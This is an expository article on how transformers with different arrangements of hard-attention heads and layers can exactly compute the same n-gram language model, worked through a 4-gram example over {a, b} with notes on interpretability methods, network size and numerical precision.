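# How Different Arrangements of Attention Heads and Layers Compute the Same n-gram Language Model

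## Background: n-gram models, attention heads and layers

An n-gram language model gives each possible next symbol a probability that depends only on the n−1 symbols before it. Such models go back at least to Claude Shannon's work of 1948 and were used in language technology for decades. Current systems such as ChatGPT and Claude use a neural network architecture called the transformer. Its attention heads fetch information from earlier positions in a text, and its layers, which contain these heads, run one after another. In *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, Svete and Cotterell (2024) proved that for every n-gram model some transformer assigns exactly the same probabilities, using several different arrangements of heads and layers. This matters to anyone who wants to infer how a network works from its parts, because quite different arrangements can compute the same probabilities.

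### Strings, histories and weak equivalence

An alphabet Σ is a finite, non-empty set of symbols. In a commercial language model, the symbols are tens of thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A string is a finite sequence of symbols, and Σ* is the set of all strings, including the empty one. A language model is a probability distribution over Σ*, so it gives every string a probability, and these probabilities sum to one. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) uses this definition, as does most of the theoretical literature.

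Most models work out the probability of a string $y = y_1 \dots y_T$ one symbol at a time:

$$p(y) = p(\text{EOS} \mid y)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is everything before position t, and EOS is an end-of-string symbol outside the alphabet. Without the EOS factor, the product would be the probability that a text begins with y, not that it is exactly y.

An n-gram model assumes that the probability of the next symbol $y_t$ depends only on the last n−1 symbols of $y_{<t}$. These symbols are the history of $y_t$, and n is the order of the model. The lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) identify this assumption with the Markov assumption of order n−1. Symbols near the start of a string have too few symbols before them to fill a history, so n−1 copies of a beginning-of-string symbol, BOS, are usually placed in front. The model is then a table with one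 row of next-symbol probabilities per history. Leaving BOS aside, a model with n = 4 has eight histories for an alphabet of two symbols and 125 trillion for an alphabet of 50,000 tokens.

Two language models p and q are weakly equivalent if p(y) = q(y) for every string y. This standard is demanding because the match must be exact on infinitely many strings. Much of the earlier theoretical work instead studied whether a transformer can accept the strings of some language and reject the rest. Svete and Cotterell object that this discards the probabilities, which are what define a language model. Two strings with almost equal scores can get opposite verdicts if the threshold falls between them. Weak equivalence places no requirement on how the models compute these probabilities, so a lookup table and a deep neural network can be weakly equivalent.

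### A 4-gram model over two symbols

A small model makes the later comparisons concrete. Its alphabet is {a, b} and its order is 4, so each history has three symbols. Let $x_{\text{old}}$, $x_{\text{mid}}$ and $x_{\text{new}}$ equal 1 where the oldest, middle and newest symbol of the history is b, and 0 where it is a. BOS counts as a. Then

$$k = 4x_{\text{old}} + 2x_{\text{mid}} + x_{\text{new}},$$

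and the next-symbol probabilities are P(EOS) = 0.1, P(a) = 0.1 + 0.1k and P(b) = 0.8 − 0.1k. In other words, k is the history read as a three-digit binary number.

| History (oldest to newest) | k | P(a) | P(b) | P(EOS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a a a | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| a a b | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| a b a | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| a b b | 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| b a a | 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
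| b a b | 5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| b b a | 6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| b b b | 7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

After "abba" the history is b, b, a, so k = 6 and the next symbol is a with probability 0.7. The probability of the complete string "abba" is the product of five factors. The first a follows three BOS symbols (k = 0) and has probability 0.1. The first b also has k = 0 and has probability 0.8, the second b has k = 1 and probability 0.7, the final a has k = 3 and probability 0.4, and EOS has probability 0.1. The product is 0.00224.

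All eight rows differ, and every string has a positive probability. A weakly equivalent network must therefore produce the correct row after every possible prefix, which requires information about all three symbols. If it had only the last two, b and a, it could not determine whether P(a) should be 0.3 or 0.7.

### One transformer layer, step by step

Suppose a transformer has read "abba" and has to produce the row for k = 6. This description follows *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of recipes for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights.

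The network first turns each position i into a vector $h_i$, which encodes the symbol at that position and the position's number. The number matters because attention by itself is indifferent to order. An attention head then computes three further vectors at each position by multiplying $h_i$ with three weight matrices. They are a query $q_i$, a key $\kappa_i$ and a value $v_i$. To decide how much position i should receive from position j, the head takes the inner product of i's query and j's key:

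$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot \kappa_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where d is the length of the key vectors. This number is the score. In a language model a mask sets the score to minus infinity wherever j comes after i, so that no information flows back from symbols the model has yet to predict. A normalization function turns the remaining scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$, which are never negative and sum to one. The head's result at position i is the weighted average of the values, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. Scores and weights are easy to confuse. Scores can be any numbers, and the same scores give different weights under different normalization functions.

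A layer usually has several heads. They work in parallel on the same input, each with its own matrices, and the layer combines their results and adds them to $h_i$. The old vector stays in the sum. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately, computing

$$\text{FF}(x) = W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the layer adds this result too. Simple as it looks, the feed-forward network can do logic. For inputs that are 0 or 1, ReLU($x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ − 2) equals 1 if all three are 1, and 0 otherwise.

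The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. After any layer, it equals the initial vectors plus everything that the attention heads and feed-forward networks have added so far, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write as one equation in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability. (Real transformers also rescale vectors by layer normalization, which Svete and Cotterell leave out for simplicity.) Only attention carries information from one position to another. At the last position of "abba", the residual stream starts with the newest symbol, a, and attention heads have to bring in information about the two b's.

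After the last layer, the network may transform the vector at the current position once more. It then multiplies the vector by an output matrix that has one row for each symbol and one for EOS. This yields one number per possible continuation, and the softmax function, defined below, converts these numbers into probabilities. If the numbers are the logarithms of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, softmax returns those three probabilities.

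Heads and layers are to some extent interchangeable, whether or not the network computes an n-gram model. Yang and colleagues note that H layers with one head each can simulate one layer with H heads. Each single-head layer computes the output of one head, and the residual stream keeps the original input available while the results accumulate. The number of heads per layer is therefore a rough guide to what a network computes.

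### Hard, sparse and soft attention

The normalization function decides whether a head can read one position and nothing else. Three choices recur in the literature. Hard attention divides the weight equally among the m positions that share the highest score:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{1}{m} \text{ if } s_j = \max_l s_l, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Sparse attention uses sparsemax, a function from the paper *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016). It picks the set of weights closest to the scores, where Δ contains all lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one:

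$$\alpha = \arg\min_{p \in \Delta} \lVert p - s \rVert^2$$

Soft attention, the standard in practice, uses softmax:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}}$$

If the four positions of "abba" have scores 0, 1, 1.5 and 0, hard attention gives them weights 0, 0, 1 and 0, sparse attention gives 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 0, and soft attention gives about 0.11, 0.30, 0.49 and 0.11. With values of 1 for b and 0 for a, the hard and sparse heads return exactly 1, while the soft head returns about 0.78 because it also gives some weight to the a's. Doubling all the scores gives sparse attention the same weights as hard attention, but raises the soft head's output only to about 0.93.

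Rescaling the attention scores by a finite factor cannot make soft attention exactly match hard attention. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* that a softmax weight is exactly 0 only if a mask forces it, and exactly 1 only if there is just one position to attend to. Svete and Cotterell therefore prove their exact results for hard and sparse attention and leave soft attention, which would require analyzing approximation error, to separate work.

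### Mechanisms, circuits and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover a network's mechanism, the sequence of internal steps that computes its output, from its activations and weights. Researchers often describe a mechanism with a circuit, a subset of the network's components and the connections between them that reproduces most of the network's performance on some task. Ideally the circuit is necessary (the behaviour gets worse when it is removed) and sufficient (the behaviour persists when everything else is disrupted). Barez and colleagues report that circuits are seldom small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60 to 80 percent of the variance in a behaviour.

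The evidence for a circuit comes mostly from interventions. One of these is ablation, which removes a component's contribution to see what changes. The simplest version replaces the component's output with zeros, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) repeats an objection from earlier work that zero is an arbitrary choice. For example, suppose a head in the 4-gram model writes 1 when the oldest symbol in the history is b and 0 when it is a. Zeroing this head after "abba" makes the rest of the network process the history as a, b, a, and P(a) falls from 0.7 to 0.3. After "aaba" the same ablation changes nothing, even though the network uses the head just as much. Mean ablation instead substitutes the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its output on another input. Both keep the network closer to its normal range of activity and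 remove only the information that varies across the dataset.

Resample ablation is one name for activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with the one it had in a run on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend two inputs that differ in a single respect. "abba" and "aaba" are such a pair, since their histories differ only in the oldest symbol. We run the network on "aaba" and save one head's activation, then run it on "abba" with the saved activation in place of the head's own. If P(a) drops from 0.7 to 0.3, an effect of 0.4, the head carried the information about the oldest symbol. If P(a) stays at 0.7, either the head did not carry that information or another component also supplied it.

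That ambiguity is why the direction of patching matters. Here "abba" is the clean input and "aaba" the corrupted one. Patching corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and patching clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that when either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, the first test finds neither and the second finds both. Some authors count zero and mean ablation as forms of activation patching, whereas *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes to reserve the term for swaps between runs, which it also calls interchange interventions.

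### "Multiple orthogonal mechanisms"

Svete and Cotterell raise the problem of interpretation themselves, describing their constructions (the explicit choices of weights behind their proofs) as "multiple orthogonal mechanisms" that simulate n-gram models equally well. "Orthogonal" here means different in kind, not at right angles. The mechanisms belong to separate networks and differ in how the history reaches the last position: through several heads that each read one earlier position, through a stack of layers that pass symbols forward step by step, or through a single head that reads the whole window.

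Svete and Cotterell conclude from this that there seems to be no "canonical way" to tell whether a transformer has learned an n-gram model from individual components, such as the positions its heads attend to. This conclusion might apply only to looking at one head at a time, and not to ablation, patching and circuit analysis of the whole network. Or it might mean that even good causal evidence can fit more than one explanation, which statisticians call a failure of identifiability.

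The proofs cannot settle this for trained networks. Svete and Cotterell say that their constructions show only that such mechanisms exist, and that models used in practice may well work differently. For instance, the constructions rely on very sparse representations, while trained networks usually have dense ones. In *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) also distinguish between representing a model and learning it from data. A network may be able to represent all eight rows of the table above but not learn them in training, or it may learn them in a way nobody has described.

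## Exact constructions with one head per position or one layer per position

Theorem 3.1 of Svete and Cotterell states that every n-gram language model has a weakly equivalent transformer with hard attention, one layer and n−1 heads. Theorem 3.2 states the same for a transformer with n−1 layers and one head. Both networks first collect the symbols of each position's history, in order, in one vector, and then look up the matching row of the n-gram table. They differ only in how they collect the symbols.

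Both theorems allow one more head or layer than necessary, and the indices in the proofs differ by one from place to place, so this section uses its own numbering. Let t be the last position the network has read. The network predicts the symbol at t+1 from the history, which occupies positions t−n+2 to t. Position 1 holds BOS, so "abba" occupies positions 2 to 5. To predict what follows it, the 4-gram model over a and b uses the symbols at positions 3, 4 and 5.

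### How a head finds a single position

To retrieve the symbol two places back, a head at position 5 must give position 3 a higher score than any other position, and the same weights must give position 498 the highest score when the head is at position 500. Each position could have its own one-hot vector, which is a list of zeros with a single 1, only if strings had a maximum length. The head could then match positions by inner product, which is 1 for two identical one-hot vectors and 0 for two different ones. Because Σ* contains strings of every length, one-hot vectors for all positions would need infinitely many entries.

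Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, met a similar problem when they built transformers that simulate Turing machines, which are idealized computers that read and write symbols on a tape. They represent a number x by the list x, 1, −x, −1, which layer normalization rescales to length 1. Two such vectors have an inner product of 1 only if they represent the same number. Svete and Cotterell name this work as their inspiration and use a shorter vector for the same purpose:

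$$u(m) = \left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{m}},\ \sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{m}}\right)$$

The squares of the two entries add up to 1, so u(m) has length 1 for every m. The first entry shrinks as m grows, so different numbers give different vectors. The inner product of two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, and it equals 1 only if the vectors are equal.

Head h, which has to read h positions back, uses u(t) as its query at position t and u(j+h) as its key at position j:

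$$q_t = \left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{t}},\ \sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{t}}\right), \qquad \kappa_j = \left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{j+h}},\ \sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{j+h}}\right)$$

Their product reaches its maximum of 1 only if t = j+h, that is, at j = t−h. The position encoding at j already contains u(j), u(j+1), u(j+2) and so on, so the weight matrices only have to pick out the right pair of entries, and the network does not have to compute any square roots. All heads share the same query matrix, and only the key matrix depends on h.

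For t = 5 and h = 2, the query is (0.447, 0.894), and the scores are as follows.

| Position j | Symbol | j + h | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BOS | 3 | 0.9885 |
| 2 | a | 4 | 0.9982 |
| 3 | b | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | b | 6 | 0.9991 |
| 5 | a | 7 | 0.9971 |

Hard attention puts all its weight on position 3, even though position 4 is less than a thousandth behind. The value matrix copies the one-hot vector of the symbol, so the head returns exactly b. (Dividing the scores by √d, as transformers usually do, would not change their order.)

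The margin is roughly 1/(8t³), so it shrinks quickly as strings get longer and is about 10⁻⁷ at t = 100. This does not affect a proof over the real numbers, but it matters on a computer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so beyond t ≈ 160 even a perfectly computed score for the neighbouring position rounds to 1. The head would then divide its weight between two symbols. Yang and colleagues note that the margin of Merrill and Sabharwal's encoding also shrinks with length, which is a particular difficulty for softmax attention.

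They also give a recipe without this weakness. The query is (t−h, 1), the key is (2j, −j²), and the score is therefore

$$2(t-h)j - j^2 = (t-h)^2 - (j-t+h)^2.$$

In the same example the five scores are 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. Position 3 scores highest, by 1, and the margin stays at 1 for strings of any length. But the entries grow without limit, whereas those of u(m) always lie between 0 and 1.

Near the start of a string, a head may have no position to read. For example, at t = 2, head 2 would have to read position 0. With the encoding u, scores fall as j+h moves away from t, so this head attends to position 1 and correctly returns BOS. A single BOS is therefore enough. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) likewise uses a first layer whose heads attend to the first position when they would otherwise reach past the beginning. Svete and Cotterell instead use n−1 copies of BOS,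 numbered from −n+2 to 0. This numbering does not work as written, because √(1/m) has no real value when m is 0 or negative, but counting from 1 fixes it.

### One layer with several heads

After the network reads "abba", the vector at position 5 already contains the newest symbol, a, in slot 1. Head 1 copies b from position 4 into slot 2, and head 2 copies b from position 3 into slot 3. The slots are separate parts of the vector, so they preserve the order of the symbols. If both heads wrote to slot 1, the layer would add the three one-hot vectors, and the sum would be the same for the histories b, b, a and a, b, b.

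Let (1, 0) stand for a and (0, 1) for b, and let BOS share the vector of a, since the example model treats the two alike. The three slots then read

$$x = (1, 0,\ \ 0, 1,\ \ 0, 1).$$

This vector contains all the information the 4-gram model uses, but not yet in a form that a single matrix can convert into the right probabilities. A matrix can only add separate contributions from the three symbols, and the log probabilities in an arbitrary n-gram table are not sums of this kind.

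### From the history to the probabilities

The read-out has two steps, and the first turns the three one-hot symbols into a one-hot history, a vector with one entry for each of the eight possible histories. Each entry is the logical AND of three conditions. For b, b, a they are that the oldest symbol is b, the middle one is b and the newest one is a. The ReLU unit for an AND of three inputs extends to any number m of conditions, as Svete and Cotterell show:

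$$\text{ReLU}(w \cdot x - (m-1))$$

Here w has a 1 at each of the m entries of x that must be 1, and 0 elsewhere, so w·x counts how many of the conditions hold.

In the example, m = 3. The unit for b, b, a has w = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1), so w·x = 3 and it outputs 1. The unit for b, b, b has w = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1), which matches x in only two slots, so it outputs 0. The unit for a, a, a matches in one slot and also outputs 0. Exactly one of the eight units is active after any prefix, because each slot holds exactly one symbol.

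The second step multiplies this one-hot history by the output matrix E. It has a column for each history, and its entries are the logarithms of the n-gram probabilities:

$$E_{y,\,\text{history}} = \log p(y \mid \text{history})$$

Multiplying a matrix by a one-hot vector selects one of its columns. After "abba", the selected column is the one for b, b, a. Its entries are log 0.7, log 0.2 and log 0.1, which softmax converts back to the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

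The network does this at all positions in parallel, so for "abba" it reproduces all five factors of the n-gram model and their product, 0.00224. The general proof is the same calculation with symbols instead of numbers. Each of the transformer's factors equals the corresponding factor of the n-gram model, so the two models assign the same probability to every string.

Softmax with finite inputs never returns 0, so Svete and Cotterell allow −∞ as an entry of E so that the model can assign probabilities of zero. Selecting a column then requires the convention that 0 times −∞ is 0. The example model requires neither −∞ nor this convention, because all its probabilities are positive.

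Svete and Cotterell use this read-out for both theorems, but others are possible. The number k is a weighted sum of entries of x, so a feed-forward network can also compute ReLU(k), ReLU(k−1) and so on up to ReLU(k−6). With Yang and colleagues' recipe for piecewise-linear functions, a constant plus a weighted sum of these seven numbers can take any eight values at k = 0, …, 7, including the eight logarithms of P(a). After "abba" the units return 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The first six are active, but they are also active after "bbb", so no unit stands for the history b, b, a. The probabilities are exactly the same as before.

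### Why n−2 heads are enough

The network above uses two heads for a 4-gram model, although Theorem 3.1 provides for three. It needs one fewer because the newest symbol is already in the residual stream, so no head has to fetch it.

Svete and Cotterell's proof discards the newest symbol. In their formal definition, each head has its own residual connection, so every head's vector includes the newest symbol. They use an output matrix to subtract it, leaving only what the head retrieved. (ReLU units can also do this subtraction, since −ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = −z for any number z.) The n−1 heads must then supply all n−1 symbols of the history.

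The outline of the proof and the lemmas index the heads differently. In the outline, head h reads the symbol h places before the one to be predicted, so head 1 reads the newest symbol. In the lemmas, the query comes from the newest symbol's position, and head h reads the symbol h places before that. Heads 1, 2 and 3 at position 5 then fetch the symbols at positions 4, 3 and 2, which are b, b and a. The read-out treats them as the newest, middle and oldest symbols, selects the row for a, b, b and gives P(a) = 0.4 instead of 0.7. The string "abbb" also gives 0.4, where the correct value is 0.8, because the network has erased the only symbol in which the two strings differ and is left with the same three symbols.

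The theorem holds despite this indexing error. Numbering the heads from 0 to n−2 fixes it, because head 0 then reads its own position. Another fix is to leave the newest symbol where it is and use only heads 1 to n−2, which saves a head and shows that n−1 is only an upper bound on the number of heads needed. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* saves a head the same way in its first layer, where k−1 heads and the current symbol together supply k symbols.

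By this count, a trigram model (n = 3) needs one head. A bigram model (n = 2) needs none, because its history is just the newest symbol, whose one-hot encoding is already a one-hot history. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) likewise reads a table of bigrams directly off the embedding and output matrices of a transformer without any layers. For larger n, fewer than n−2 heads are enough. The construction in Svete and Cotterell's Theorem 3.3 uses a single head for every n, but its read-out is more complicated.

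### One head per layer

The network of Theorem 3.2 has the same slots, but every head reads only the previous position. Each position starts with its own symbol in slot 1 and its other slots empty. Layer ℓ then copies slot ℓ of the previous position into slot ℓ+1 of the current one, and the residual connection preserves what is already there. For "abba" this gives the following slots, with the newest symbol first and a dash for an empty slot.

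| Position | Input | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BOS, –, – | BOS, BOS, – | BOS, BOS, BOS |
| 2 | a, –, – | a, BOS, – | a, BOS, BOS |
| 3 | b, –, – | b, a, – | b, a, BOS |
| 4 | b, –, – | b, b, – | b, b, a |
| 5 | a, –, – | a, b, – | a, b, b |

Position 1 has no predecessor, so its head reads position 1 itself and fills the slots with BOS. Position 5 ends up with a, b, b, which is the history b, b, a read from newest to oldest. It gets the oldest symbol, the b at position 3, without ever attending to position 3. In layer 1, position 4 copies that b into its own slot 2, and in layer 2, position 5 copies it from position 4.

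The proof that this always works is by induction on the number of layers. The claim is that after ℓ layers, slots 1 to ℓ+1 at position t hold the symbols $y_t, y_{t-1}, \dots, y_{t-\ell}$ and the remaining slots are empty. (Symbols from before the start of the string count as BOS.)

The claim holds for ℓ = 0, because slot 1 of the input holds $y_t$ and the other slots are empty. Suppose the claim holds after ℓ−1 layers. At position t−1, slot ℓ then holds the symbol ℓ−1 places before t−1, which is $y_{t-\ell}$. The head of layer ℓ reads position t−1, because it has the same queries and keys as head 1 in the one-layer network. It copies $y_{t-\ell}$ into the empty slot ℓ+1 at position t and leaves the other slots unchanged. So the claim also holds after ℓ layers.

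After n−2 layers, all n−1 slots are full and the read-out can begin. As with the heads, Theorem 3.2 provides one more layer than the copying needs. The vectors in the proof have only n−1 slots, so another copying layer would have no empty slot to fill. Svete and Cotterell's diagram also shows n−2 steps, from stage 1 with one symbol to stage n−1 with the full history. Their written induction, though, starts at ℓ = 1 with a description of the input that is correct only for ℓ = 0.

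In the informal outline of the proof, every layer shifts the whole of the previous position's vector down by one slot and adds it. The formal proof copies only one slot, and only this version works. If layer 2 shifted everything, position 5 would receive a second copy of the b in its slot 2. The read-out unit for b, b, a would then return 2 instead of 1, and the units for b, b, b and a, b, a would each return 1 instead of 0. The output matrix would add up columns for different histories, making P(a) about 0.98 instead of 0.7. To prevent such errors, these constructions usually have each layer write only to entries that are still zero, as Yang and colleagues describe, which makes the network resemble a simple program that sets every variable exactly once.

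After the copying is finished, position 5 has the same three symbols in the same slots as in the network with several heads, and the rest of the two networks can be identical. The networks copy the symbols differently, which shows in their attention weights. In the one-layer network, head 2 attends two positions back, and a higher-order model needs heads that attend further back. In the layered network, all heads attend to the previous position whatever the order of the model, so a map of the attention weights in a single layer would look the same for a trigram model and a 10-gram model.

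The number of heads and layers does not determine the route either. Single-head layers can replace the heads in one layer, so the two heads for "abba" can also sit in successive layers, with one reading position 4 and the other reading position 3. This network has two layers with one head each, like the copying network, but its second layer fetches the oldest symbol directly rather than through position 4.

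Attention can read the previous position in several ways. Yang and colleagues describe one in which the position encoding marks only whether a position is odd or even. One head gives its highest score to all even positions and another to all odd ones, and each head selects the rightmost of its highest-scoring positions. At position 5, the "even" head correctly finds position 4, while the "odd" head finds position 5 itself. At position 4, the "odd" head finds the predecessor, position 3. A feed-forward network then keeps the correct result. If the attention mask hides the current position as well as later ones, the previous position is the last one visible, so a head can find it with any score that increases with position.

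### How large the networks are

By Theorem 5.1, every n-gram model has a weakly equivalent transformer with hard attention whose working vectors have O(n|Σ|) entries and whose read-out vector has O(|Σ|ⁿ⁻¹) entries. Each entry of the working vectors needs O(log |y|) bits for a string of length |y|. O(…) means that the size grows at most in proportion to the expression in brackets.

The working vectors are fairly small. Counting BOS as a symbol in Σ, the layered network's vector has n−1 slots of |Σ| entries each, plus four entries for the position. Each head of the one-layer network has two slots of |Σ| entries each, plus 2n entries for positions. For n = 4 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens plus BOS, the layered network's vector has 150,007 entries, and each head of the one-layer network has 100,010.

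Almost all the space goes into the read-out, which needs one unit for each of the roughly 125 trillion possible histories. The output matrix contains the entire n-gram table, uncompressed. Svete and Cotterell point out that the final vector could in principle be as short as |Σ|+1, with one entry for each possible continuation. For instance, the feed-forward network could itself multiply the one-hot history by E and pass on only the log probabilities. This would shorten the final vector but not shrink the read-out as a whole, because the feed-forward network would still contain the same 125 trillion units. A smaller read-out is possible only if the table has some regularity to exploit.

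The depth of the layered network depends on n but not on the length of the string. Svete and Cotterell compare it with a construction that Bingbin Liu and colleagues published in 2023 for a wider class of finite automata. These machines read a string one symbol at a time and remember only which of finitely many states they are in. Svete and Cotterell calculate that a version of that construction whose depth doesn't depend on string length would take (|Σ|ⁿ⁻¹)²(n−1) log |Σ| layers for an n-gram model. With two symbols, n = 4 and logarithms to base 2, that is 192 layers instead of two or three. The n-gram construction needs far fewer layers because it can ignore everything before the last n−1 symbols.

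The bound on the number of bits does not apply to the exact networks described in the proofs of Theorems 3.1 and 3.2. Their position encodings contain numbers such as √(1/2) and √(1/3), which are irrational and have no finite binary expansion. Svete and Cotterell chose these encodings to keep all entries bounded and to score positions with an ordinary inner product. For Theorem 5.1 they replace them with encodings that contain the position t itself, and with a less common scoring function, such as

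$$s_{tj} = -|\,j - (t-h)\,|.$$

This score is 0 at the right position and at most −1 everywhere else. Sparse attention also needs a margin of 1 to put all its weight on one position, and the paper's result for sparse attention uses the same score. But saving bits doesn't require the unusual function. The recipe with 2j and −j² also has whole-number entries and a margin of 1, and its score is an ordinary inner product. j² has about twice as many binary digits as j, so the number of bits still grows only logarithmically.

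A position in a string of a million symbols thus takes 20 bits, or 40 for its square. No encoding could do fundamentally better, because telling T positions apart takes at least log₂ T bits. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume logarithmic precision in their transformers, because it is just enough to represent positions and sums over them. An n-gram model produces a symbol at every step, so the bound holds for the number of computation steps as well as for the length of the text. A transformer that simulates a Turing machine may compute for many steps without producing output, and then the length of its output doesn't limit the precision it needs.

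The theorem's bit count covers only the working vectors. The output matrix contains logarithms such as log 0.7, which are usually irrational too. A physical computer has to round them, so its probabilities match those of the n-gram model very closely but not exactly.

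## A single head, mixed arrangements and the move to softmax

In the networks built so far, every head attends to exactly one position. Theorem 3.3 of Svete and Cotterell drops this restriction and shows that every n-gram model has a weakly equivalent hard-attention transformer with one layer and one head. The head attends to the whole history at once, and a deeper feed-forward network then recovers the symbol at each position.

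### One head for the whole history

At position t, the head gives position j the score

$$s_{tj} = -\text{ReLU}(t-n+2-j).$$

The score is 0 for every position in the history and negative for every earlier one. The n−1 positions in the history tie for the highest score, so each gets a weight of 1/(n−1). After "abba", the scores for positions 1 to 5 in the 4-gram network are −2, −1, 0, 0 and 0, and the weights are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3.

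A plain average of one-hot vectors would lose the order of the symbols, so Svete and Cotterell multiply the one-hot vector at position j by 10⁻ʲ before the head averages the vectors. The average then contains one number for each symbol of the alphabet, and the decimal places of that number encode the symbol's positions.

Their example is a 5-gram model with the history a, b, a, a. After rescaling, the number for a is 0.1011 and the number for b is 0.0100. The first decimal place belongs to the oldest symbol and the last to the newest, so a stands in the first, third and fourth places and b in the second. (The paper's equation for this example has slips in the exponents, but the rescaled numbers are right.)

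The rescaling is necessary because the raw numbers shrink by a factor of ten with each further position. Each position in the history contributes exactly one digit 1, so the rescaled numbers always add up to 0.1111. Dividing the raw numbers by their sum and multiplying by 0.1111 therefore gives the rescaled numbers. A ReLU network cannot divide by a variable, so the proof assumes that the feed-forward network receives an already normalized vector.

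The feed-forward network then extracts the digits one after another. If x is the number for some symbol, its i-th digit is

$$d_i = 1 \text{ if } 10^i x - \sum_{j<i} 10^{i-j} d_j \ge 1, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

If x = 0.1011, then 10x = 1.011, so the first digit is 1. Subtracting 10 for the first digit from 100x leaves 10.11 − 10 = 0.11, so the second digit is 0. The third step leaves 101.1 − 100 = 1.1 and the fourth leaves 1011 − 1000 − 10 = 1, so the third and fourth digits are both 1.

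Each digit depends on the ones before it, which is why the network needs n−1 layers. It processes all symbols of the alphabet in parallel. A ReLU network cannot jump from 0 to 1, but here it does not have to. The remainder z in each step is either at least 1 or less than 1/9, so a ramp between these values gives exactly the right digit:

$$d = \tfrac{9}{8}\left(\text{ReLU}(z-\tfrac{1}{9}) - \text{ReLU}(z-1)\right).$$

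Svete and Cotterell use a much steeper ramp, which gives the same result on every value that occurs. The digits are the 0s and 1s that the earlier networks keep in their slots, so the same read-out works on them.

### The cost in precision

The factor 10⁻ʲ uses one decimal place for each position in the string, not just those in the history. Storing 1,000 decimal places takes about 3,300 bits, so the precision the network needs grows linearly with the length of the string, whereas in the earlier constructions it grows only logarithmically. In 32-bit arithmetic, 10⁻ʲ rounds to 0 from position 46 on, and the head would return nothing. Svete and Cotterell remark that they see no equally straightforward way to use only a logarithmic number of bits.

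There is a way, although it is not in their paper. Any n−1 consecutive positions leave different remainders when divided by n−1. The network can have n−1 slots and place the symbol at position j in the slot numbered j mod (n−1). In "abba", the history occupies positions 3, 4 and 5, which have the remainders 0, 1 and 2. The symbols b, b and a are therefore in different slots, and three times their average is a vector with one symbol per slot, without any digits to decode. (Weights such as 1/3 have no finite binary expansion, but a feed-forward network can correct the small rounding error.)

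The newest symbol is in a different slot at each step, so the read-out also needs t mod (n−1). It uses one unit for each combination of history and remainder, so the 4-gram model needs 24 units instead of eight. Only the scores still depend on the position itself, which takes a logarithmic number of bits. The attention weights are exactly those of Theorem 3.3, with a third on each of three positions, but the feed-forward network processes the result differently.

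### Several heads in several layers

Svete and Cotterell put either all the heads in one layer or one head in each layer. The following derivation extends their constructions to the arrangements in between, which need no new parts. Suppose every position already holds its last w symbols. The next layer has H heads, which read the positions w, 2w, …, Hw places back and copy all w symbols from each. Every position then holds its last (H+1)w symbols.

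At the start w is 1, because each position holds only its own symbol. Each layer multiplies this number by H+1, so L layers with H heads each are enough if

$$(H+1)^L \ge n-1.$$

If the last layer could fetch more symbols than the history contains, the network doesn't use the extra ones. For L = 1 the formula gives n−2 heads, as before. For H = 1 it gives about log₂(n−1) layers, far fewer than the n−2 layers of the network that copies from the previous position each time.

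The two networks with one head per layer are the same size for the 4-gram model, but they differ in size for a 9-gram model, whose history has eight symbols. A one-layer network can collect these symbols with seven heads, which read 1 to 7 places back. A network with one head per layer can collect them in seven layers that each read the previous position, or in three layers that read 1, 2 and 4 places back.

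In the three-layer network, position 20 holds symbols 19 and 20 after the first layer. In the second layer it copies symbols 17 and 18 from position 18, and in the third it copies symbols 13 to 16 from position 16. Symbol 13, the oldest, reaches position 20 by way of positions 14 and 16. In the seven-layer network it passes through every position from 14 to 19, and in the one-layer network it reaches position 20 directly.

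*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) uses a similar doubling construction. Its transformers have one head per layer and simulate finite automata by combining information in a binary tree. Their depth grows with the logarithm of the maximum input length, since an automaton's state can depend on the whole string. For an n-gram model, the tree can stop once it covers n−1 symbols.

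The condition (H+1)^L ≥ n−1 is also necessary if every head reads a single position, chosen by position alone, and the table depends on all n−1 symbols. This is because each layer can multiply the number of positions whose symbols reach position t by at most H+1. This limit does not apply to the averaging head, which reads many positions at once.

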